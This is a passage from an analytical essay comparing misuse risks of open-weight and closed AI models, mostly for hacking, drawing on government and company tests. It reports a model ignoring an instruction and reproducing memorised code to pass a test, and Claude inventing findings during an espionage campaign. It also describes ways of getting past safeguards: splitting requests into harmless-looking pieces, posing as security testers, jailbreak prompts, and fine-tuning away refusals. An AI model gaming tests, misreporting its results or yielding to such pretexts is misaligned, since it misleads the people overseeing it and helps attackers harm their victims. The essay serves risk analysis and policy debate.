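Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from the letter. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused it of trying to "kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, an investor, said that open weights compete with its business strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reported these attacks and added that Anthropic had a direct grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models.

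Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the matter. It sells access to models that nobody else can host without its permission, and a free model that is nearly as good puts pressure on its prices. Most of what Amodei asked for would help Anthropic as well. Limits on distillation would make its models harder to imitate, and chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals. But he opposed the ban, the measure that would have protected Anthropic from those rivals most directly, and he acknowledged this protective effect. The mandatory tests he wanted would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

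Anthropic has also used the argument about marginal risk when it suited the company. In June 2026 the American government ordered it to bar foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. It objected that the capability behind the order was already widely available from other companies' models. Developers of open models defend releases with the same comparison. Anthropic's two positions are compatible, because it can still cut off a customer or shut down a closed model. The Next Web called this distinction both coherent and "extremely convenient".

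Some people make the argument for reasons other than commercial interest. Bengio's group depends on open models for its research. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented whistleblowers against OpenAI, expressed similar fears about future models in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He rejected the idea that openness will make AI safer because it made software safer.

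Supporters of open weights have money at stake too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, hoped that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). According to Lambert in *Kimi K3*, Chinese developers first opened their models mainly because they needed users, attention and feedback.

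A company can use openness against its competitors. In an October 2022 email made public in a lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as good as GPT-3. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison, 2026). A company's business also does not always predict its position. OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, yet both signed the letter within days of its publication.

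A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, and it matters most when outsiders cannot check. When Anthropic reports that an unreleased model is too dangerous to publish, the public has to take much of that on trust, and Anthropic gains if people believe it. A chip company's prediction that open models will mostly help defenders also needs evidence. But Amodei's point that a developer cannot recall a downloaded file is true whether or not people trust him, even though it helps him sell a closed model.

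## What does a downloaded model allow that a closed service prevents?

Once people download a model, its developer cannot filter their requests, ban them, fix or withdraw their copies, control retraining or see what they do with it. How much an attacker gains depends on how well those controls work on a closed service.

### Filters

A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone can run the model without them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

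People who want to misuse a closed service have to disguise their requests. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes an Iranian who was using its Claude models to develop software to spy on other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user broke the work into pieces that looked harmless.

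Filters can also limit a person to weaker models. A researcher in another of Anthropic's cases was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave limited help, mostly with planning and data analysis. But its filters allowed the stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher meant harm.

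A strict filter achieves less if people can send the same request to another model. One platform resold Claude to virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A good enough open model would also answer those requests, and its developer could never tighten the rules on copies already downloaded.

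### Bans

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were some of the accounts it banned in that time.

People who lose an account often find another way in. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. A French-speaking activist got in without an account by using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use Claude at the key owner's expense. The activist used them for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and Anthropic found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's requests were also harder to spot because they were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners.

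Bans still hinder attackers, who have to keep finding new accounts or keys and may lose access in the middle of an operation. Someone running a downloaded model has neither problem.

### Fixes and withdrawals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's 2025 open models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it, and a criminal who benefited from the fault would have reason to keep the old one.

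The provider of a closed model can also switch it off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A provider can therefore withdraw a model quickly and restore it later, but withdrawal also affects law-abiding customers, who lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

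The closest equivalent for an open model is for a site such as Hugging Face to delete its download page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual users, but not to someone determined to find a copy.

Models without safeguards are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It also found 8,164 repackaged versions of such models, compressed to run more easily on ordinary computers. Most people who repackage these models are not the ones who removed the safeguards, so deleting an original leaves copies under other names and on other sites.

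### Retraining

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards such as refusal training are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 Chat model for less than $200. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that in 2026 researchers spent less than $500 on computing to retrain Kimi K2.5, a newer and far larger model. These figures exclude the researchers' time and skill, but they are tiny compared with the cost of building a leading model.

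*Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two versions with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, about a third of the answers gave real assistance. The article adds that removing safeguards gets harder as models get larger, and can make a model perform worse.

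Removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge. An attacker could also train it in the skills a particular crime needs, but that may not be enough to make a weak model dangerous. OpenAI tried this on its gpt-oss models and reported that the harmful versions still did not reach its threshold for high capability.

When customers fine-tune a closed model, the provider keeps the weights and can inspect their training examples or withdraw the fine-tuned model. Researchers have still removed safeguards by fine-tuning closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes removing them as far cheaper with public weights, but *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which a few dollars of fine-tuning was enough on a commercial service. I therefore put less weight on the price than on what happens afterwards, because a provider that learns of the problem can close the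 loophole. The developer of an open model would have to build the protection in before release, and none of the methods tested in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) met all the researchers' requirements.

### The official test of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers without adding filters, much as a private user would.

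The testers first made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. The best jailbreak they tried tended to make the answers less detailed.

They then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It refused none. Security researchers also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and nothing in these tasks indicated a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the user admits to bad intentions, which few attackers need to do.

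CAISI also asked the models sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2's advice would work.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it tested only what people can get from GLM-5.2 by asking. It left the model's refusal training in place, but anyone with the weights can remove it, so the refusals in the first test don't show what a determined attacker would face. By contrast, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the providers' filters switched on, and an ordinary customer cannot switch those filters off.

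A model that never refuses may still fail. On the full set of V8 flaws, CAISI scored each model by how far it got towards a working exploit:

| Model | Share of possible exploit steps achieved |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview (closed, limited access) | 57.2% |

This comparison makes the closed models look more useful to a criminal than they are. CAISI turned off their system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have them on. A criminal would be choosing between an open model that always helps and a more capable closed one that may refuse or report the attempt to someone who can act on it.

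The same weakness appeared in a stronger open model a few weeks later. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks.

### Hardware and skill

Small open models run on a laptop or a home graphics card. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the modified models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on this hardware. Models of this size are far less capable than the ones that worry most critics.

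The largest models need much more hardware. The security researcher Joshua Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a private copy of GLM-5.2 can run on eight H200s, Nvidia chips made for data centres. At the price Lambert assumed, about $100 a day per chip, renting eight would cost roughly $800 a day. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take ten just to hold the weights, and more to run the model.

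Few individuals could run a very large downloaded model themselves, though criminal gangs and governments could. Removing the model's safeguards takes further skill, but once one person has done it and shared the result, others can download it.

Rented hosting reduces both obstacles. A user can rent chips by the hour or pay a company that has already set up the model. 10a Labs found a commercial service that sells access to a model without safeguards for $0.20 per million input tokens, so sending it the equivalent of several long novels costs less than a dollar.

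An attacker who uses a hosting company gives up some of the privacy of running a downloaded model, because the company can monitor its customers, though it may not want to. Saxe expects a black market in hosted open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. One skilled group could then serve many customers who couldn't run the model themselves. So I think the hardware requirement limits how many people can operate a large model much more than how many can use it.

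### Attackers use closed models too

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

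Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers got round this by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic detected the group through its monitoring only after the attacks had begun. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. If the group had been running its own copy of an open model, the developer would have noticed nothing, and the victims would have had to discover the break-ins by other means.

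The campaign is strong evidence that a closed service can fail to prevent a serious attack. It is weaker evidence that the attackers would have done as well with an open model, because the best open models were less capable than Claude at the time. Even Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

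In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the Claude users it had banned included Russian spies, data thieves and weapons developers. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most heavily protected models. The stronger protections may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the misuse. Access to Mythos was also restricted, so fewer people could misuse it.

### Why known cases are a poor comparison

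Almost everything known about these attacks comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. Anthropic could read their requests, link their accounts and publish what it found. Nobody has such records for a model that runs on private computers.

In one of Anthropic's own cases, a military researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets, including sites in Taiwan. The researcher connected this software to another AI model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts, but it had no control over the other model. If the researcher had used only that model, the project would probably never have appeared in a public report.

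Providers also miss some misuse. The virologists' platform used an arrangement under which the service keeps no record of customers' requests, and Anthropic generally cannot see what people do with Claude's answers outside the service. The trend in known cases is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

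Saxe argues that the fear of being logged had kept many attackers away from the best closed models, and that GLM-5.2 removed that fear. This is plausible but hard to test, because the people Anthropic caught were evidently willing to take the risk, and its records contain no trace of those who stayed away.

Researchers can study open models indirectly by looking at what people publish. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, found 11,598 models on Hugging Face without the usual safeguards, downloaded an average of 15,461 times. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them for violating its content policy. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious. Models without the usual safeguards are therefore widely available, and some people build tools for crime with them. The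 number of resulting crimes can't be inferred from these figures, since one download may lead to thousands of scams and another to none.

Some developers are trying to make models traceable by hiding identifying patterns in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making these patterns survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem.

Misuse of closed models is easier to discover, which can badly distort a comparison with open ones. Suppose criminals misuse closed and open models 1,000 times each, and investigators discover 300 of the closed cases but only 10 of the open ones. The public record would contain thirty times as many cases of closed-model misuse, although the true numbers are equal. A long list of attacks that used Claude is therefore not evidence that open models are safer, and the shortage of known cases involving open models does not prove that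 there are many hidden ones. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the testers see every attempt, including those that fail.

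## How much do open models help people attack computer systems?

Breaking into an organisation takes several steps, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the next. An attacker first needs a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. To use a flaw, the attacker has to find it and then build an exploit. A working exploit often gives control of only one computer, which may hold nothing of value, so the attacker then collects more passwords and moves through the network towards the data or machines they want.

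Most tests of AI models measure only part of this.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A flaw that people already know about | Make the flawed program fail |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | Build an exploit |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company's network | Move through the network in 32 steps |
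| CyScenarioBench | A simulated network, with a scenario based on real incidents | Plan and carry out an attack in several stages |

A high score on an early step of an attack does not always predict success at later steps. CyberGym reported 759 program crashes, from which manual checks confirmed nine new flaws, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Nobody had yet turned those nine into exploits.

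### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person who knew little about security, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten.

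At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar tests by AISI, open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

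AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers that would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. The overall estimate of 4 to 7 months combines these results with those from the short tasks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

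AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for that step or because it lost track of a long task. The reason would matter to an attacker, because a competent hacker could do one hard step by hand and let the model continue, but would have to supervise a model that kept losing track of the task throughout.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

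An Opus run costs about $85, which is very little for work that takes an expert 20 hours, so the saving from using V4-Pro hardly matters to someone attacking a single company. It matters more to someone attacking a thousand companies, who would pay about $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with V4-Pro. But these are prices per run, not per successful attack. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps if failures are random but not if the model fails at the same step every time.

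The simulated network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the models started with access to it. These conditions help open and closed models alike, so they affect the estimated gap between the two less than they affect estimates of real damage. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Refusals barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the testers asked again.

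The study also came too early to settle the most important question, which is whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Those jumps were among the largest AISI had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before them. AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would go further.

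### Why Kimi K3 scored 32% without a working exploit

Kimi K3 then took the lead among open models. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

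The agencies concluded that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. It succeeded in one run in ten. If each run independently has that chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed runs might alert the victim, a risk the simulation did not include.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so for 20 on average.

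Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives models partial credit for progress towards a working browser exploit. The model has to reach the faulty code and make the program crash, then gain the ability to read and change the program's memory, then take control of what the program does next, and finally make it run code of the attacker's choosing. Only the last step gives the attacker full control. A model that got a third of the way with every flaw would score about 33% without producing a working exploit.

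A specialist may be able to finish a partial exploit and save days of work, while a beginner would be stuck with a program that crashes. K3's score therefore suggests that it helps people who already know how to write exploits more than it helps those who don't.

### GLM-5.3 and complete exploits

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 crossed the line that K3 had not. The company offered it through an API on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Anthropic, compares it with Claude Mythos Preview. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, gives the fullest account of the figures.

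On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Z.ai had published a much higher score of 54.4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), and had described it as more than double GLM-5.2's. Since GLM-5.2 completed almost no exploits, Z.ai must have been counting milestones rather than complete exploits.

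| Model | Share of milestones | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | About 0% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | About 0% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54% | 12% |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | 14% |

Anthropic counted the complete exploits. The milestone scores come from the government testers, except for GLM-5.3's, which comes from Z.ai. Small differences between these scores mean little, since CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in an earlier test. Anthropic's 14% for Mythos Preview doesn't contradict the 20 out of 41 that the agencies found for the best models, because the agencies averaged over several models, while Anthropic counted every attempt by a single model.

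The table also shows why a modest rise in the milestone score can matter a lot. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 but produced no more complete exploits, while the next 22 points came with 50 more.

Anthropic's second test used programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically searches open-source software for flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of what the program did in 4% of runs, and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all 100 tasks. As Antipov points out, the two-percentage-point gap matters less than the fact that earlier models could hardly do this.

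Two further experiments came closer to what an attacker would do. A researcher gave GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser, which Anthropic has not named, and asked it to look for weaknesses. Within a day, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Another researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash details of two known flaws, at least one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a reliable attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took about 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. The second attack would threaten only people who had not updated their software, but criminals often target them.

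Anthropic's results need an outside check because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI has no product to sell, although it works for the US government, which sees China as a rival. Z.ai's own figures are a poor check, because Z.ai benefits when people believe its model is powerful.

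#### How easily the safeguards failed

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused every direct order to attack a remote computer. When the testers falsely described the job as a lawful security test, it went ahead in 64% of trials. A second prompting technique raised that to 92%, and altering the weights raised it to 100%. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing and left the model almost as capable as before. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

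The 64% reflects how Z.ai trained the model, and better training might lower it, while the 100% results mostly from publishing the weights. Anthropic's comparison therefore fairly describes what an attacker faces, but only part of it is evidence that Z.ai was careless.

Another tester, the security firm Irregular, saw no refusals at all in its tests of GLM-5.3. The nonprofit SaferAI had found the same with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

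#### Irregular's 13 scenarios

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, where the model has to choose a line of attack, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when something fails. It completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines at once, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. Irregular called this its best result so far for an open-weight model.

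The cheating in the headline came from separate tests. In one, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of that code in training, and reproducing it from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the reviewers examined. In another, Irregular told the model not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did.

A model can easily find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it remembers, but this would not help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. Some tests of finding flaws may therefore exaggerate what a model can do to real software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects tests of both open and closed models. It does not affect the three completed attacks, because the model had to explore those networks.

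### How long the gap lasts

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind the best closed models depend on the test. CAISI put the gap at about four months. Epoch AI combined several measures into an index of hacking ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Irregular had first seen comparable results from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 also nearly equaled Mythos Preview, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced that model on 7 April.

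Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, so the release of GLM-5.3 in August may have given ordinary criminals their first chance to use a model of this kind. The release therefore added more to what attackers could do than it would have if Mythos Preview had been on general sale.

The headline comparisons from August can overstate GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's newer Fable 5, and ChinaTechNews reported 83.8% for Mythos 5. CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw, and the best models now have similar scores. CAISI's wider set of tests still placed GLM-5.3 months behind.

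### Attacks on real, up-to-date software

Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports the most realistic experiment so far. The experiment used a weakness in how developers publish software. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix and learn where the flaw is before the fix reaches users. During this short period, called the patch gap, an attacker can use the flaw against people who are running the latest version available to them.

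Exploiting that gap used to take a lot of skill and time. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack on each version of Firefox, using only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Loading the resulting web page would have sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

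The fixes alone were not enough for the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox. The browser has several layers of protection, so the model also had to use a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model interfered. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

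A beginner could not have spent $1,000 and expected the same result, because the whole project cost more than $100,000, including failed experiments and a realistic test environment. The team spent about as much again trying to attack Chrome and failed. Anthropic's cheap attack on known flaws is consistent with this, because the researcher told the model what the flaws were. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed against Chrome. They expected the weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released in early November.

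Even with a reliable browser exploit, an attacker still has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it, as *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) notes about the Firefox attack. Criminals do this regularly, but GLM-5.3 did not do it in the experiment.

### Who gains from an open model

None of these tests measured uplift directly. That would require comparing how often people succeed at the same task with and without the model. The tests show what a model can do almost alone, so they are most informative about attackers with little skill. Someone who could never have written a browser exploit gains a great deal from a model that succeeds in 12% of attempts.

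Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that a competent, well-funded team can already get into any organisation it wants by traditional methods. If so, an open model gives that team few new targets but could let it attack more organisations at once, with fewer people. In his earlier essay, Saxe also described an underground economy in which some groups sell access to networks, others sell tools and others handle the money. He thinks no single task holds most of these businesses back, so a private AI agent that helps a little with many tasks might change them more than one brilliant exploit would.

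This is still a prediction. Saxe himself points out that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for several years, but attackers have not transformed their operations with it. He also expects defenders to benefit more than attackers, because they outnumber attackers and have more computing power.

### Cases outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of real attacks with open models. In August 2026 the security firm Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. An open-source agent can run on an open-weight model or, just as easily, on a closed model through its API. The Taiwan case is therefore evidence about freely available attack software, and it is evidence of harm from open weights only to the extent that the agents ran on open-weight models.

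Events in October were more alarming but no easier to connect to open models. So many serious flaws came to light, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting software GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". Specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though Lambert notes that the industry had a long history of such thefts before AI.

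*PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers found the two critical PHP flaws using closed models from OpenAI and Google. As of 26 October, attackers had exploited a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). A large number of newly disclosed flaws creates work for both attackers and defenders, but it is not evidence that an open model has caused a break-in.

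### Lambert's argument from silence

On 6 October, over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued in his essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the predicted disaster had not happened. His evidence, as Blanco (2026) summarises it in *GLM-5.3*, was that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected a clear increase in incidents, but one that looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

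He considered this a test of a prediction. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Anthropic had written, more cautiously, that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

The lack of reports is decent evidence against the strongest of these predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let ordinary criminals shut down hospitals and banks across a country within weeks, people would have noticed, even if investigators couldn't identify the model.

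The quiet month is weak evidence against a smaller increase in attacks. If there were normally, say, 100 serious attacks a month, chance alone would often move the total to 90 or 110. A model that caused ten extra attacks would therefore not stand out, but one that caused 100 extra would. The quiet month is compatible with both Lambert's "acceleration" and Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do.

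Looking for attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 by name is even less informative, because a victim who finds an exploit usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Attackers also need time to set up a new tool and choose targets, and spies in particular try to remain undetected for months after they get in. Five or six weeks is enough time to rule out an immediate collapse, but far too little to count the victims of espionage.

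Lambert partly revised his view on 30 October. He still mostly stood by the essay but said he was "nervous about it", and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products, but that this could change.

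His claim about April is also weak because defenders had a head start before GLM-5.3 arrived. Trusted defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview and had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If the weights of Mythos Preview had become public on the day Anthropic announced it, attackers would have had the same tool while many of those flaws were still unknown to the people who could fix them. The calm in September therefore doesn't show that April would have been calm if the weights had been public then.

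## How much could open models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Making a biological or chemical weapon requires handling physical materials, and a mistake can set someone back weeks or make them ill. A hacker can test an exploit on a spare computer and, if it fails, try again a minute later. A language model can't do the physical work of making a weapon, so a high score on a biology test is weaker evidence of danger than a working browser exploit. But a successful biological or chemical attack could do far more harm than a hack, and there is no quick fix for an epidemic comparable to a software update.

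### What a language model could supply

An attacker needs several things, and a model that only gives advice is better at supplying some than others. (Models trained on genetic sequences instead of text raise separate questions.)

| What the attacker needs | What a language model could supply |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | A great deal, since it can find and explain published research |
| A plan | Much of it, including likely reasons for a failed experiment |
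| Laboratory skill | Coaching, but no practice |
| Materials and equipment | Advice on what to get, but not the goods |
| A way to deliver the weapon | Advice, but no testing |

An attacker must succeed at every step, so their overall chance of success is the chances for each step multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 50% chance of understanding the science, a 40% chance of making a workable plan, a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work, and a 20% chance each of getting the materials and delivering the weapon. Their chance of doing all five is 1 in 2,500. A model that guaranteed the first two and changed nothing else would raise it to 1 in 500.

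In this example, the model makes an attack five times as likely even though the laboratory work is by far the hardest step. People often argue that the difficulty of this work makes a model harmless, but that is true only if almost nobody without training can do the laboratory work successfully, which researchers can test.

### The largest laboratory trial

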